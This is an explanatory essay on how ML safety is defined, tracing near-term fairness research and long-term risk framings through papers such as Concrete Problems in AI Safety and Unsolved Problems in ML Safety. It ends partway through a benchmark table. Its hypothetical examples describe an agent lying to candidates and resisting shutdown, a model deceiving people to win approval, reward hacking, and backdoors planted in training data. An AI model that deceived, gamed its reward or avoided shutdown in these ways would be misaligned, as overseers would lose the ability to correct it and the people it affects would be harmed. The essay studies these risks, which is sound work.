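# How ML safety research is defined: long-term and near-term risk framings

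## What is ML safety, and how did its near-term and long-term sides form?

Machine learning (ML) is the part of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs get their behaviour from data. A developer picks a model, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and an objective function, which scores how well the model does its task. A training algorithm then changes the numbers until the score is good. ML safety is research on keeping the resulting systems from causing harm. Researchers disagree about its exact scope, and much of the dispute is between those who start from the systems people use today and those who start from far more capable systems that may come later.

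A harm is damage to people or to things they value. A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, such as a medical model giving confident answers about a kind of patient it has no data on. A risk is a possible harm, weighed by how likely it is and how bad it would be. Near-term risks come from systems in use now or soon to be. Long-term risks come mainly from later, more capable systems, or have very long-lasting effects.

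AI safety is broader than ML safety because it includes theory and governance as well as technical work on ML, though many authors use the terms interchangeably. Alignment means making a system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit on the long-term side, works on a demanding version of this problem. Its *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* is about aligning machines more intelligent than people with their operators' goals. AI ethics is research on fairness, accountability, transparency and the social effects of AI, and has its own conferences and traditions.

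### One employer, two framings

Suppose an employer trains a model on ten years of its hiring records and uses it to rank new applicants. The objective function rewards the model for predicting whom the firm's managers would have picked. If those managers tended to pass over women, a model that scores well will tend to do the same on every application. The harm falls on one applicant at a time, and most will never find out.

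Suppose that some years later the same employer hands its recruitment to an autonomous agent, a system that plans and carries out long series of actions with little supervision. The agent can write to candidates, spend money and run other software, and its objective is to fill every vacancy as cheaply as possible. A capable agent might pursue that objective in ways nobody wanted, such as lying to candidates about the pay. Switching the agent off would leave vacancies open, so an agent that plans well enough has a reason to avoid being switched off. If the agent is weak, the staff notice the problem and switch it off. The long-term worry is about agents that control much more than recruitment and are so capable that the staff can't notice the problem or can't switch them off.

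Researchers with the near-term framing start from the first case and ask how error rates differ between groups of applicants, how a rejected applicant can contest the result, and whether the firm should use such a model at all. Researchers with the long-term framing start from the second case and study how to specify a goal properly, how to oversee a system that is faster than its overseers, and how to ensure that people can still shut it down.

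In both cases, the employer wrote down an objective that was not quite what it wanted (or ought to have wanted). But according to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), AI safety researchers often trace a failure to a mis-specified objective function, while AI ethics researchers trace it to social and technical systems that carry old inequities forward. For the hiring model, the first diagnosis suggests repairing the objective, while the second suggests asking why the firm treats its past decisions as evidence of merit and who had a say in that.

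### Why the definition matters

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that the boundary of the field affects what researchers have to read, who collaborates with whom, which standards reviewers apply, and whom outsiders treat as experts and invite into political discussion. They add that these effects grow stronger once a field has its own journals, conferences, funders and departments.

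A funder who defines ML safety as preventing catastrophes won't fund a researcher who audits hiring models. A safety workshop may reject her paper as off topic, so she publishes at a fairness conference and finds her co-authors there. Nobody thinks of her when a parliament wants to hear from safety experts. But if the definition is wide enough to include her, a colleague who studies shutdown in future agents must compete for the same grants against work that has results to show this year. Harding and Kirk-Giannini favour the wide definition, but their point about boundaries holds whichever definition one prefers.

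### The long-term side

Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, traces concern about advanced AI back to the early days of the field. In 1965 I. J. Good warned of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines improve themselves until they leave human intelligence far behind. When early predictions of human-level AI failed, most researchers turned to narrow systems for particular tasks, and many came to believe that talking about anything more ambitious could damage their respectability. Baum dates the near-term faction, which he calls "presentists", from this period, and he calls the long-term faction "futurists". On his account, the preference for near-term AI began largely as a professional norm about what counts as proper science. He also finds a different motive among presentists, which is concern for people whom present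 systems harm.

A few writers outside the mainstream continued to focus on long-term risks. The most relevant here are Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Both wrote about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. In Roytburg and Miller's summary, Bostrom reasoned that the possible outcomes of superintelligence range so widely, from very good to catastrophic, that alignment research has to come before it, while Yudkowsky argued that any superintelligence built with current methods would escape control and lead to human extinction.

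Much of this rests on an ethical premise that Baum spells out. If all lives count equally, future lives count too, and there could be vastly more of them than there are people alive today. Even a small probability that AI ends or redirects that future would then outweigh most present concerns. Baum notes the irony that other people prioritize addressing racial bias because of the same principle of equality.

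Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and remarks by several celebrities brought these ideas to a wide audience just as deep learning, the training of large neural networks, began to produce striking results. Elon Musk then gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that was to distribute the money to researchers. The gift was about five times the combined annual budgets of two older institutes, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, which GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put at about $1 million each.

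### The fairness side

In the same years, researchers organised around a different worry, that algorithms could be unfair. Hardt and Barocas, in *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, announced a workshop for 12 December 2014 at the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS, to address anxieties about ML's role in decisions on employment, healthcare, education and policing. They were prompted by a White House review of "big data" from earlier that year, which had warned that data-driven decisions could discriminate even where nobody intends it. NeurIPS's page for the workshop lists questions such as how a classifier can stay accurate without discriminatory bias, and how to test an existing classifier for compliance with a policy. The hiring model above would have fit the workshop's scope.

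The topic was new. One attendee, who wrote the report *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (mathbabe, 2014), had left a job in 2011 to study these questions and knew of nobody else working on them at the time.

By 2018 the workshop and several like it had grown into a conference, held at New York University's law school. Many of its committee chairs were law professors, according to the blog post _Critical reflections on FAT* 2018_. The *Proceedings of the 1st Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency* include a paper by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, one on gender stereotypes in Bollywood films, and one on how much accuracy a binary classifier loses when it is made fair. In *Four Years of FAccT* (the conference's later name), Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) collected 224 papers from the conference's first four years and found that ML and quantitative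 work on fairness took up an outsized share, leaving less room for broader policy and governance. Technical work was therefore common on the near-term side as well as the long-term side, and a good deal of early fairness research consisted of formal definitions and proofs.

### The 2015 research priorities

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) put near-term and long-term research into one programme. An earlier version with the same title is dated 23 January 2015, six weeks after the fairness workshop. Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley, Daniel Dewey was a research fellow at Bostrom's institute, and Max Tegmark is a physicist who was president of the Future of Life Institute. More than 8,000 people signed an open letter supporting the priorities.

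The short-term part covers economics (which jobs machines will take over, and what policy can do about it), law and ethics (liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, privacy) and computer science for robust systems. The computer science has four headings: verification (proving that a system meets its formal requirements), validity (whether those requirements were the right ones), security (protection against manipulation) and control (people's ability to step in after the system has started to run).

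Of these, validity matters most for later events. Russell and colleagues write a verification theorem in the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". A system for which this theorem holds can still do harm if φ is false in the real world or ψ is the wrong requirement. Their example of a wrong ψ is a robot vacuum cleaner that is told to clean up as much dirt as possible and can empty its own container. It will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. The requirement should have been a clean floor. No proof can catch this kind of mistake, because "desirable" has no formal definition to check ψ against.

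The long-term part applies the same four headings to systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Verification now includes systems that rewrite themselves, for which Gödel's incompleteness theorem is an obstacle to the obvious method of proof. Under validity, a sophisticated agent may seize its own reward signal, a larger-scale version of the vacuum cleaner problem. Security now includes "containers" for untrusted systems, and control includes "corrigible" systems, which do not resist attempts to shut them down or repurpose them.

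The four long-term headings are all technical, and the social questions, including economics and law, appear only in the short-term part. That part has no separate entry on discrimination by algorithms. Race, class and gender come up once, as lines along which the losses from automation may fall. I do not think this shows hostility, since the document describes its examples as far from exhaustive. Still, a reader who used it as a guide to the field would not have found the Montreal workshop's subject there.

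Russell and colleagues justify the long-term part by comparing it to home insurance, which is worth a modest outlay if the chance of fire is merely non-negligible. They quote Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the chain reaction. The argument supports the modest investment they ask for, but it doesn't establish how large that investment should be or how to divide a budget between later catastrophes and present harms.

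### Steinhardt's two questions

Later in 2015, Jacob Steinhardt wrote an essay for fellow researchers, *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* (2015). He was a graduate student at Stanford and science adviser to a grantmaker (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Jacob Steinhardt, August 19, 2015*, 2015). Steinhardt separated the question of whether AI deserves the same engineering care as a bridge from the question of whether it deserves precautions beyond that.

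He answered yes to the first, even for the short term, and thought that ML fell short of the ordinary standard. ML models are opaque and lack separate parts that an engineer can inspect and replace. They are also fragile when the data change. He cited a program for recognising names in text whose accuracy fell from 92% on one dataset to 58% on another that looked much the same. Nobody could say in advance under what conditions a model would keep working. Steinhardt expected few ML researchers to dispute any of this, but thought that few were working on these problems.

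He tentatively answered yes to the second question. Here he set a high bar, "global catastrophic" risk, which he took to mean risk to a large fraction of the world's population. He wrote that a system that harms a few people is a legal liability but perhaps doesn't justify a major precautionary effort. He was referring only to extraordinary precautions, and he wanted ordinary ones as well. But taken out of context, the remark could easily become a definition of the whole field that excludes the hiring model.

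One of his arguments that the problem is especially difficult rests on the difference between facts and values. When an AI learns something false, its wrong predictions expose the error, but an AI that learns the wrong values can keep predicting accurately and never be corrected in this way. He concluded that capabilities improve more easily than goals, and he regarded this asymmetry as fundamental, not as a flaw of the methods of 2015.

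Steinhardt's list of possible global catastrophes contains cyber-attacks, autonomous weapons, a capable system with too narrow a goal, mass unemployment and the loss of human understanding of opaque systems. Russell and colleagues had put unemployment and autonomous weapons under short-term priorities. The two texts date from the same year and share many concerns, but they put these topics in opposite categories. Russell and colleagues seem to classify topics by when the research is needed, while Steinhardt seems to go by how bad things could get.

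He proposed research on value learning, learning from weak or partial supervision, formal specification, transparency, and strategic assessment of the risks. He expected many of these to improve existing systems as a side benefit, which again narrows the gap between near-term and long-term work.

### *Concrete Problems* and the study of accidents

The dispute became public in 2016. Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute watched all four White House symposia on AI that summer and remarked, in the introduction to an interview (Conn, 2016, *Transcript*), on how often speakers insisted that the talks should deal only with short-term issues. Kate Crawford of Microsoft called worry about superintelligence a distraction from present discrimination.

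*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., June 2016) took a different approach. Its six authors, including Steinhardt, worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The paper is about accidents, which it defines as "unintended and harmful behavior" that can result from bad design in real-world AI systems. More loosely, an accident happens when a designer has a task in mind, but the system built for it produces harmful results that nobody expected. The definition doesn't depend on when the harm occurs or how large it is, so a knocked-over vase and a catastrophe both count if they happen this way.

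"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by where the design went wrong and illustrates each problem with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. Much of the paper concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward.

| Where the design goes wrong | Problem | What the cleaning robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| The objective is wrong | Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that way is faster |
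| The objective is wrong | Reward hacking | Switch off its own vision, so that it finds no mess |
| The objective is right but too costly to check often | Scalable oversight | Throw out a stray phone like a sweet wrapper, since it can seldom ask people what they have lost |
| The objective is right but the learning is flawed | Safe exploration | Try out a wet mop on an electrical outlet |
| The objective is right but the learning is flawed | Distributional shift | Carry office habits onto a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

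The discussion of side effects in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* illustrates its method. There are too many kinds of damage to penalise each one separately, so the paper considers a general penalty for changing the world. The simplest penalty is the distance *d*(*sᵢ*, *s*₀) between the present state, *sᵢ*, and the starting state, *s*₀. It fails because a robot penalised for every change will also try to prevent the changes that other people make. A better version compares the future under the robot's policy with the future under a passive policy, π_null, in which the robot does nothing. This leaves out whatever would have happened anyway. But doing nothing can be harmful, for example when the robot is halfway through carrying a heavy box. The result also depends on how the designer measures distance, since some measures would count a spinning fan as constant change.

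The third idea in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is to penalize an agent's influence. Information theory offers a measure called "empowerment", the maximum mutual information between an agent's possible actions and its future state, or roughly how many bits of control it has. But empowerment measures how precisely an agent can control its environment, not how large its impact is, so an agent with a single button that cuts the power to a million homes has only one bit. The paper presents all three ideas as openings for research and doesn't claim to have a solution.

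Distributional shift fits the hiring model more closely. A common assumption, "covariate shift", is that the mix of inputs *p*(*x*) can change while the relation *p*(*y*|*x*) between an input and the right answer stays fixed. For the employer, this would mean that different people now apply but the same qualifications still predict the same performance. Amodei and colleagues point out that this assumption is strong and untestable, so a model that relies on it can fail without any sign.

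"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discussed extreme scenarios only briefly. Public discussion had focused on superintelligent agents with the wrong objective, but the paper argued that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents" and that doing so could make the discussion speculative and imprecise. It did not say that such scenarios were impossible. It concluded that the risk of larger accidents was harder to gauge, and that it was prudent to develop an approach to safety that would stay relevant as systems grew more powerful. It also named three trends that could make accidents worse: the growing promise of reinforcement learning, more complex environments, and systems that act on the world directly instead of only giving advice.

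The claim that one line of research serves both time scales is plausible for a problem like penalizing side effects, which a designer would face with an office robot and with a far more capable planner. It is less plausible for problems that change as systems become more capable. Amodei and colleagues themselves say that an agent may need to be quite sophisticated before it can hack its reward in a dangerous way, so researchers may learn little about such an agent from experiments on a simple one.

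The definition excludes deliberate harm, such as a criminal using an ML system to break into websites. It also excludes a surveillance system that works exactly as its owner intended. The hiring model is harder to place. If the employer never meant to discriminate, the result fits the definition because it is unintended, harmful and caused by a badly chosen objective. But "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists fairness under "related problems", along with privacy, security, abuse, transparency and policy, as work that overlaps with its own. It expresses strong support for work on fairness and calls research on all these topics urgent. The paper discusses the vase example but leaves discrimination in hiring to other researchers, although its definition doesn't require that division.

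Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite the accident definition as an early example of the view that AI safety means all research on preventing or reducing harms from AI. That reading seems too broad to me. The definition sets no limits on time or scale, but it covers only unintended harm that comes from a system's design.

Roytburg and Miller instead place *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in the long-term tradition, as the work that turned the worries of Bostrom and Yudkowsky into a technical agenda. They connect side effects with Bostrom's paperclip scenario, in which a machine sacrifices everything else to its goal of making paperclips, and scalable oversight with the supervision of a superintelligence. The paper gives them some support. It acknowledges that MIRI had already studied a few of the same problems "at a more philosophical level", and Paul Christiano, a co-author, had a grant from the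 Future of Life Institute. Olah's post on Google's research blog, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, described the five problems as forward-thinking and long-term, although the paper says that they are ready for experiments today. Both descriptions can be true, because the paper took questions that arose largely from thought about advanced AI and put them in a form that an ML researcher with no interest in superintelligence could work on.

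### Two communities by 2020

The accident framing gave ML researchers a shared list of problems, but people kept sorting the field by time. A 2018 post on the blog foldl.me divides AI safety into three horizons. Model bias, data poisoning and the lack of interpretability are short-term. Side effects, supervising reward-based learning and safe generalisation are mid-term, and the theoretical work is long-term. The mid-term group more or less covers four of the five concrete problems, placing them between short-term concerns like the hiring model and long-term ones like superintelligence.

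Others objected to the rivalry. A post that the Future of Life Institute (2018) republished that January warned against status contests over whose issue matters more, and called people who care about current systems and those who care about future ones "natural allies". A month later, fairness researchers held the first conference of their own. In 2021, an influential new definition of ML safety emphasized long-term risks and long-tail risks, which are rare, extreme events that present systems can also cause.

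## What does a definition built on long-term and long-tail risks include?

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) defines ML safety as ML research "aimed at making the adoption of ML more beneficial", with an "emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". It revises and extends the list of problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published five years earlier. Jacob Steinhardt and John Schulman helped to write both papers.

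### The wording

This definition includes the goal of making ML "more beneficial", which is broader than preventing harm. A more accurate or cheaper cancer detector would meet that goal, as would nearly all useful ML research, so the rest of the definition has to narrow the scope.

The definition is narrower partly because it requires the work to be ML research. Training a self-driving car to detect situations it can't handle counts as ML safety in this sense, but drafting a liability rule for self-driving cars doesn't, even though the rule may do a lot to make ML beneficial.

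A definition with an "emphasis" on long-term and long-tail risks gives those risks priority but doesn't exclude other work. Research on an everyday fault in a present system can still be ML safety, and a workshop reviewer could cite the definition to accept or reject a paper on biased hiring models.

Hendrycks and colleagues also focus on cases where they expect greater capabilities to make systems less safe, and on problems likely to get harder for other reasons "in this decade". Capabilities here are general skills such as reasoning, planning and writing code. This focus makes sense if safety researchers are few, because ordinary progress will fix many faults without them. For example, a better image classifier will misread fewer blurred photographs. But progress can make other faults worse. If developers reward a model whenever people approve of its answers, the model can win approval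 by deceiving people, and a model that plans well will be better at hiding the deception.

The definition starts with long-term risks but uses the short horizon "in this decade" because Hendrycks and colleagues think that safety work has to start early. They cite a report for the US Department of Defense estimating that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in its development. They also point to the internet, which its designers built as an academic tool without security in mind, so later engineers spent decades patching it. Safety methods need time to be checked, too. Alfred Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem, for example, passed peer review and stood for years before anyone found the flaw.

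These examples support early work only where later systems keep the early design. In the same paper, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that safety methods for electromechanical hardware did not carry over to software, and that methods for software won't carry over to ML. By the same reasoning, methods for 2021 models might not carry over to later systems. Their choice of problems partly reduces this risk, since the operators of almost any powerful system will want to know when it behaves unusually.

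### Four areas of research

Hendrycks and colleagues divide ML safety into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety, and they illustrate these with the example of a wet floor. Robustness corresponds to being a young adult, who is less likely than an old one to get hurt by slipping. Monitoring corresponds to a warning sign, which keeps people who heed it off the floor, and systemic safety corresponds to a fan that dries the floor faster. Alignment would correspond to a cleaner who doesn't leave the floor wet.

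Robustness research aims to make systems withstand unusual situations and deliberate attacks. The paper gives the example of a digital assistant that can use a credit card and book a flight, but books it to the wrong city. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "competent error". Such errors are harder to catch than garbled output because every step goes smoothly.

Monitoring research gives human operators ways to notice hazards. Suppose an attacker tampers with the training data for a building's face recognition system so that it admits anyone wearing a certain piece of jewellery. The system works normally for everyone else, so ordinary tests will not reveal this "backdoor". Hendrycks and colleagues suggest contests in which some researchers hide backdoors in models and others try to find them.

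Alignment research deals with the objective an AI system is given. Designers often can't measure what they want, so they use a measurable proxy. In a boat-racing game where the proxy was the score, an agent scored highly without finishing the race, while going the wrong way, catching fire and crashing into other boats. If a neural network scores how well an agent serves people, the agent gains by finding actions that the network wrongly scores highly, just as an attacker would. Making the network more robust to attack therefore also makes it harder for the agent to game.

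Systemic safety research uses ML to protect the surroundings ML systems run in. For example, models could find and repair weaknesses in ordinary software to keep attackers from taking over or stealing an ML system. Hendrycks and colleagues also want forecasting tools for political leaders. They cite the Cold War, when misunderstandings between governments brought the world close to catastrophe several times even though nuclear weapons worked reliably.

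This definition is broader than the study of accidents that Amodei and colleagues described in 2016. It also covers attacks, theft, and bad decisions that governments make using systems that work as designed.

### Scope and scores

Hendrycks and colleagues name policy, privacy, fairness and ethics as related work on ML's effects on society. They "strongly support" this work but, for reasons of scope, discuss only papers about how to build safe systems. They don't seem to think the related work is less important, since they call policy and governance integral to safe deployment and say they focus on technical work because they expect most of their readers to be technical researchers.

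Even so, the paper's definition places most fairness research just outside ML safety, as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* does. But Hendrycks and colleagues also list fairness, along with wellbeing, among the values that machines should learn to represent. Under this definition, teaching a model what people consider fair is ML safety, while checking whether a hiring model treats women fairly belongs to a neighbouring field.

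In the paper's appendix, Hendrycks and colleagues assess twelve problems and score the importance of each from one to three. They distinguish near-term risks to the reliability of a single system, to an organisation's safe use of a system, and to the institutions that steer ML. A fourth category covers future risks of all these kinds, and they judge that work on any of the twelve problems would reduce these future risks. They also mark the problems where work would directly help with long-tail hazards, which include "Black Swans", rare events that hardly anyone foresees and that have very large effects.

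| Area | Problem | Near-term risks it reduces | Helps with long-tail hazards | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Black Swans and tail risks | System, organisation | Yes | 2 |
| Robustness | Resisting attackers | System | No | 2 |
| Monitoring | Detecting anomalies | System, organisation | Yes | 3 |
| Monitoring | Calibrated and honest outputs | System, organisation | No | 3 |
| Monitoring | Hidden functions | System, organisation | No | 3 |
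| Alignment | Learning human values | Organisation, institutions | No | 3 |
| Alignment | Turning values into action | System | Yes | 2 |
| Alignment | Proxy gaming | System | No | 3 |
| Alignment | Clarifying values | Institutions | Yes | 2 |
| Alignment | Unintended consequences | System, organisation, institutions | No | 2 |
| Systemic safety | ML for cybersecurity | System, organisation, institutions | No | 2 |
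| Systemic safety | Informed decision-making | Organisation, institutions | Yes | 2 |

Progress on any problem on the list reduces at least one near-term risk, so people can see the use of the work without believing in superintelligence. But the importance scores exclude these near-term benefits, so a method that only made hiring models fairer would get no points. A problem gets one point if progress on it reduces the risk of catastrophes, two if it directly reduces the risk of potential *permanent* catastrophes, and three if those permanent catastrophes are more plausible. Five problems get three points, seven get two, and none gets one.

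Hendrycks and colleagues want researchers to weigh how important a problem is, how neglected it is, and how much progress can be expected on it, and they score problems on all three. Resisting attackers gets the lowest score for neglect because it is among the ten most researched topics at leading conferences. ML for cybersecurity gets the same score for importance and the top score for both neglect and expected progress, so a newcomer might do more good there. They call these scores a rough sketch.

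Hendrycks and colleagues mark only five of the twelve problems in the long-tail column, fewer than the definition would suggest, and the one problem devoted to tail events does not get the top score for importance. Judging by the appendix, they mostly emphasize long-term risks.

### Long-tail is not the same as long-term

Long-term and long-tail risks are different ideas, though they are easy to confuse because the terms sound alike and appear together in the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues describe long-tail hazards as "unusual or extreme events from a long tail distribution". Their examples include both extreme events and events that are unusual but not extreme.

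One example of a long-tail risk is a self-driving car misreading a stop sign. Most stop signs are red octagons on posts, and the car will have plenty of data on those. But a sign may also be tilted, half hidden or made of lights. The car should ignore a stop sign on a shirt, on the side of a bus, or upside down in the hand of a traffic officer. Each of these scenes is rare, but there are many of them. If there are a thousand such scenes and each occurs at one junction in a million, a car will meet one about every thousand junctions. A mistake can kill people, but usually only a few at a time.

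Another example is the Flash Crash of 2010, an unusual and extreme event. Automated trading programs overreacted to odd market movements, their reactions set off further reactions, and a trillion dollars of share value disappeared within minutes.

Both examples involve existing technology. Self-driving cars already encounter unusual stop signs, and the Flash Crash happened more than a decade before the definition. Some long-term risks, however, involve no rare event. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) describes "enfeeblement", in which people could gradually hand over tasks to machines until they no longer know how to govern themselves.

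In the 2021 definition, "long-tail risks" include present-day problems that are not catastrophic. One of the paper's main examples of a long-tail problem is a car that brakes for a shirt, or fails to brake for a half-hidden sign. Harding and Kirk-Giannini are therefore mistaken when they say the phrase should be understood as roughly synonymous with "catastrophic risks". They cite the definition as a case of what they call the Catastrophic Conception, the view that AI safety concerns only or mainly catastrophic harms from future systems.

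Their account fits the priorities much better, because the importance scores measure only catastrophes. Hendrycks confirmed this in a comment for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of alignment research. He wrote that he and his co-authors had kept existential risk implicit or used the phrase "permanent catastrophe", and had avoided the term AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can), so that readers would not dismiss the paper. He then connected each of the twelve problems, including tail events, to existential risk. He argued that a powerful system that becomes unreliable in an unfamiliar situation could start using all its power to pursue the wrong thing.

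In the same Alignment Newsletter comment, Hendrycks argued for welcoming researchers who work on near-term risks. He thought safety needed thousands of people, and wanted more than a third of ML researchers to work on it. He believed research about AGI alone would never attract so many. He warned that the community would fail to grow if it ignored near-term concerns or sneered at people whose work is useful on both time scales. He also thought researchers who had not learned to act on existing risks would be harder to persuade about unfamiliar ones.

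This argument supports cooperation, but largely because near-term work can help with long-term risks. It gives a reason to include researchers who defend image classifiers against attack, since their methods may later protect the objective of a powerful agent. There is less reason to include researchers who audit hiring models, unless they help the community grow.

### How much harm could lie in the tail?

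For some kinds of harm, a few events cause most of the damage, which is a reason to prioritize rare events regardless of any concern about the far future.

Suppose ML systems cause 10,000 accidents, and the harms follow a Pareto distribution, a standard model for quantities with a few enormous values. The chance that an accident does more harm than *x* is (*m*/*x*)^*a*, where *m* is the harm done by the smallest accident. A lower exponent *a* makes very large accidents more common.

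To find how much harm the worst fraction *p* of accidents does, first work out how bad an accident must be to belong to that fraction. Setting (*m*/*x*)^*a* equal to *p* gives *x* = *m* · *p*^(−1/*a*). If *a* is greater than 1, accidents worse than *x* do a share (*m*/*x*)^(*a*−1) of all the harm. Putting in the value of *x* gives

share of harm = *p*^(1 − 1/*a*).

For the worst 1%, which is 100 of the 10,000 accidents, the results are as follows.

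| Exponent *a* | Share of harm from the worst 100 | Harm avoided by preventing half of the worst 100 | Harm avoided by preventing half of the other 9,900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 66% | 33% | 17% |
| 1.5 | 22% | 11% | 39% |
| 2 | 10% | 5% | 45% |

At an exponent of 1.1, a researcher who prevents 50 of the worst accidents does about twice as much good as one who prevents 4,950 ordinary accidents. At an exponent of 2, the researcher who prevents the ordinary accidents does nine times as much good as the other. The two do equal good at an exponent of about 1.18. Reasonable people could therefore favour either the worst accidents or the ordinary ones, because the exponent is hard to estimate.

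The number is hard to estimate because the worst events are often missing from the record. In a record of 100 accidents, the chance that none belongs to the worst 1% is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At an exponent of 1.1, the worst 1% of accidents cause two thirds of the harm. More than a third of such records would include none of them, so a good safety record would be weak evidence that the risk is low.

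The calculation depends on several assumptions. Real harms may not follow a Pareto law, and they cannot grow without limit. If no accident can be more than a million times as bad as the smallest, the worst 1% of accidents account for about 54% of total harm at an exponent of 1.1, down from 66%. The last two columns of the table also treat all accidents as equally easy to prevent, which is doubtful because engineers can practise on common accidents but may never have seen the rare ones.

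The result also depends on what counts as one accident. If a biased hiring model wrongly rejects 50,000 women, someone could count 50,000 small, everyday harms or one very large harm in the tail, and the formula doesn't specify which is right. The formula also doesn't include when harms occur, so even a very heavy tail is not a reason to work on future systems before present ones.

### From tail risk to existential risk

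A year after the definition, Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote explicitly about existential risk. They define a tail risk as "a low-probability risk that can carry large consequences" and an existential risk, or "x-risk", as one that can permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. They also describe long-tail risks as "including speculative long-term risks", so they treat long-term risks as part of the long-tail category.

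Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that existential risks differ from other risks because the harm is permanent. They measure reliability in "nines", where a system with success probability *p* has *k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*) nines. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, and one that works 99.99% of the time has four. Most products only need to reach a certain level of reliability, but Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that no level is good enough for existential catastrophe, because humanity can't survive even one failure and learn from it. If the chance of catastrophe is the same every year, adding a nine divides that chance by ten and makes civilisation last ten times as long on average. For example, civilisation would last an average of 100 years with a 1% yearly chance and 1,000 years with a 0.1% chance.

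This holds only if the system is the sole source of risk. Suppose AI and everything else each carry a 1% yearly chance of ending civilisation. The total is about 2%, so civilisation would last about 50 years on average. Another nine of reliability for AI would lower the total to about 1.1% and raise the average to about 91 years. That is a large gain but less than a doubling, and further nines would add very little until someone reduced the other risks.

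Hendrycks and Mazeika again discuss twelve problems, but with the change of subject, the list now includes honest AI, AI that avoids gaining power, and AI that cooperates well. Nine of the twelve get the top score for importance, up from five. Black Swans no longer have their own entry, though anomaly detection still covers unexpected rare events. The loss of that entry just as catastrophe became the topic suggests that "long-tail" did not originally mean "catastrophic".

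Hendrycks and Mazeika also offer a questionnaire for researchers to fill in about their own papers. Researchers describe a future scenario in which their work could prevent "the sudden, large-scale loss of life" or, if there is none, one in which it could be highly beneficial. Hendrycks and Mazeika complete the questionnaire for a well-known method that trains image classifiers on deliberately distorted pictures. They argue that the method has long-term value because an advanced AI pursuing a flawed objective would search for that objective's weak points, much as an attacker searches for pictures that fool a classifier. They admit that the particular kind of distortion in the paper may be irrelevant to such an AI.

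### Safety and capabilities

Much of the questionnaire is about a different worry, that safety research may speed up the arrival of dangerous systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika note that a more intelligent model can avoid more mistakes but can also do more damage. If a new method makes a model safer on some measure but also more capable in general, nobody can be sure that it reduces overall risk. They call the gain in capabilities a "capabilities externality" and ask safety researchers to keep it small.

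Hendrycks and Mazeika use truthfulness as one example. A model can become more truthful by gaining factual knowledge, by estimating its uncertainty more accurately, or by no longer asserting what it represents as false. Factual knowledge is a general capability that developers will pursue anyway, so they advise safety researchers to work on the other two. They are also wary of training models on user preferences, because users prefer smarter models.

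Hendrycks and Mazeika consider the objection that some long-term safety problems can't be studied without more capable systems. They reply that many useful problems are already open, and that safety researchers can wait for others to build the capabilities. They also reject the idea that a well-meaning team should race ahead to build strong AI first, because they doubt that such a team could reliably keep its lead and think the same resources might do more good in safety research.

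The reply about waiting holds as long as others will improve capabilities at about the same speed whatever safety researchers do. Waiting also leaves researchers less time to study a dangerous kind of system before companies deploy it.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which Hendrycks and Mazeika co-authored, turned the advice into a test. It appeared in the datasets and benchmarks track of NeurIPS 2024. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models. The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety, for example when a company trains a larger model and advertises its higher score on a "safety" benchmark.

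To measure each model's general capability with a single number, Ren and colleagues first collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They rescaled the scores so that each benchmark had the same average and spread, then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. A model's value on that combination is its capabilities score. Mixtral 8x22B Instruct scored 4.85, for instance, and the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat scored −7.56. The capabilities score accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models. In a separate analysis of 27 base models, which developers have not yet tuned to follow instructions, it accounted for about 78%.

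Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capabilities score and by score on each safety benchmark, and used Spearman's correlation to measure how far the two rankings agreed. The correlation is 100% if the order is identical, zero if there is no consistent relation and −100% if the order is reversed. They also compared the safety rankings with a ranking by the amount of computation used to train each model, where they could find or estimate it.

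For comparison, Ren and colleagues note that scores on the SAT and ACT mathematics tests, which American students take for college admission, have a correlation of 81.5%. The capabilities benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The researchers treat any correlation below 40% as low.

| Alignment benchmark | How it works | Correlation with capabilities | Correlation with training computation |
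|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | A language model grades answers to 80 conversational questions | 78.7% | 79.8% |
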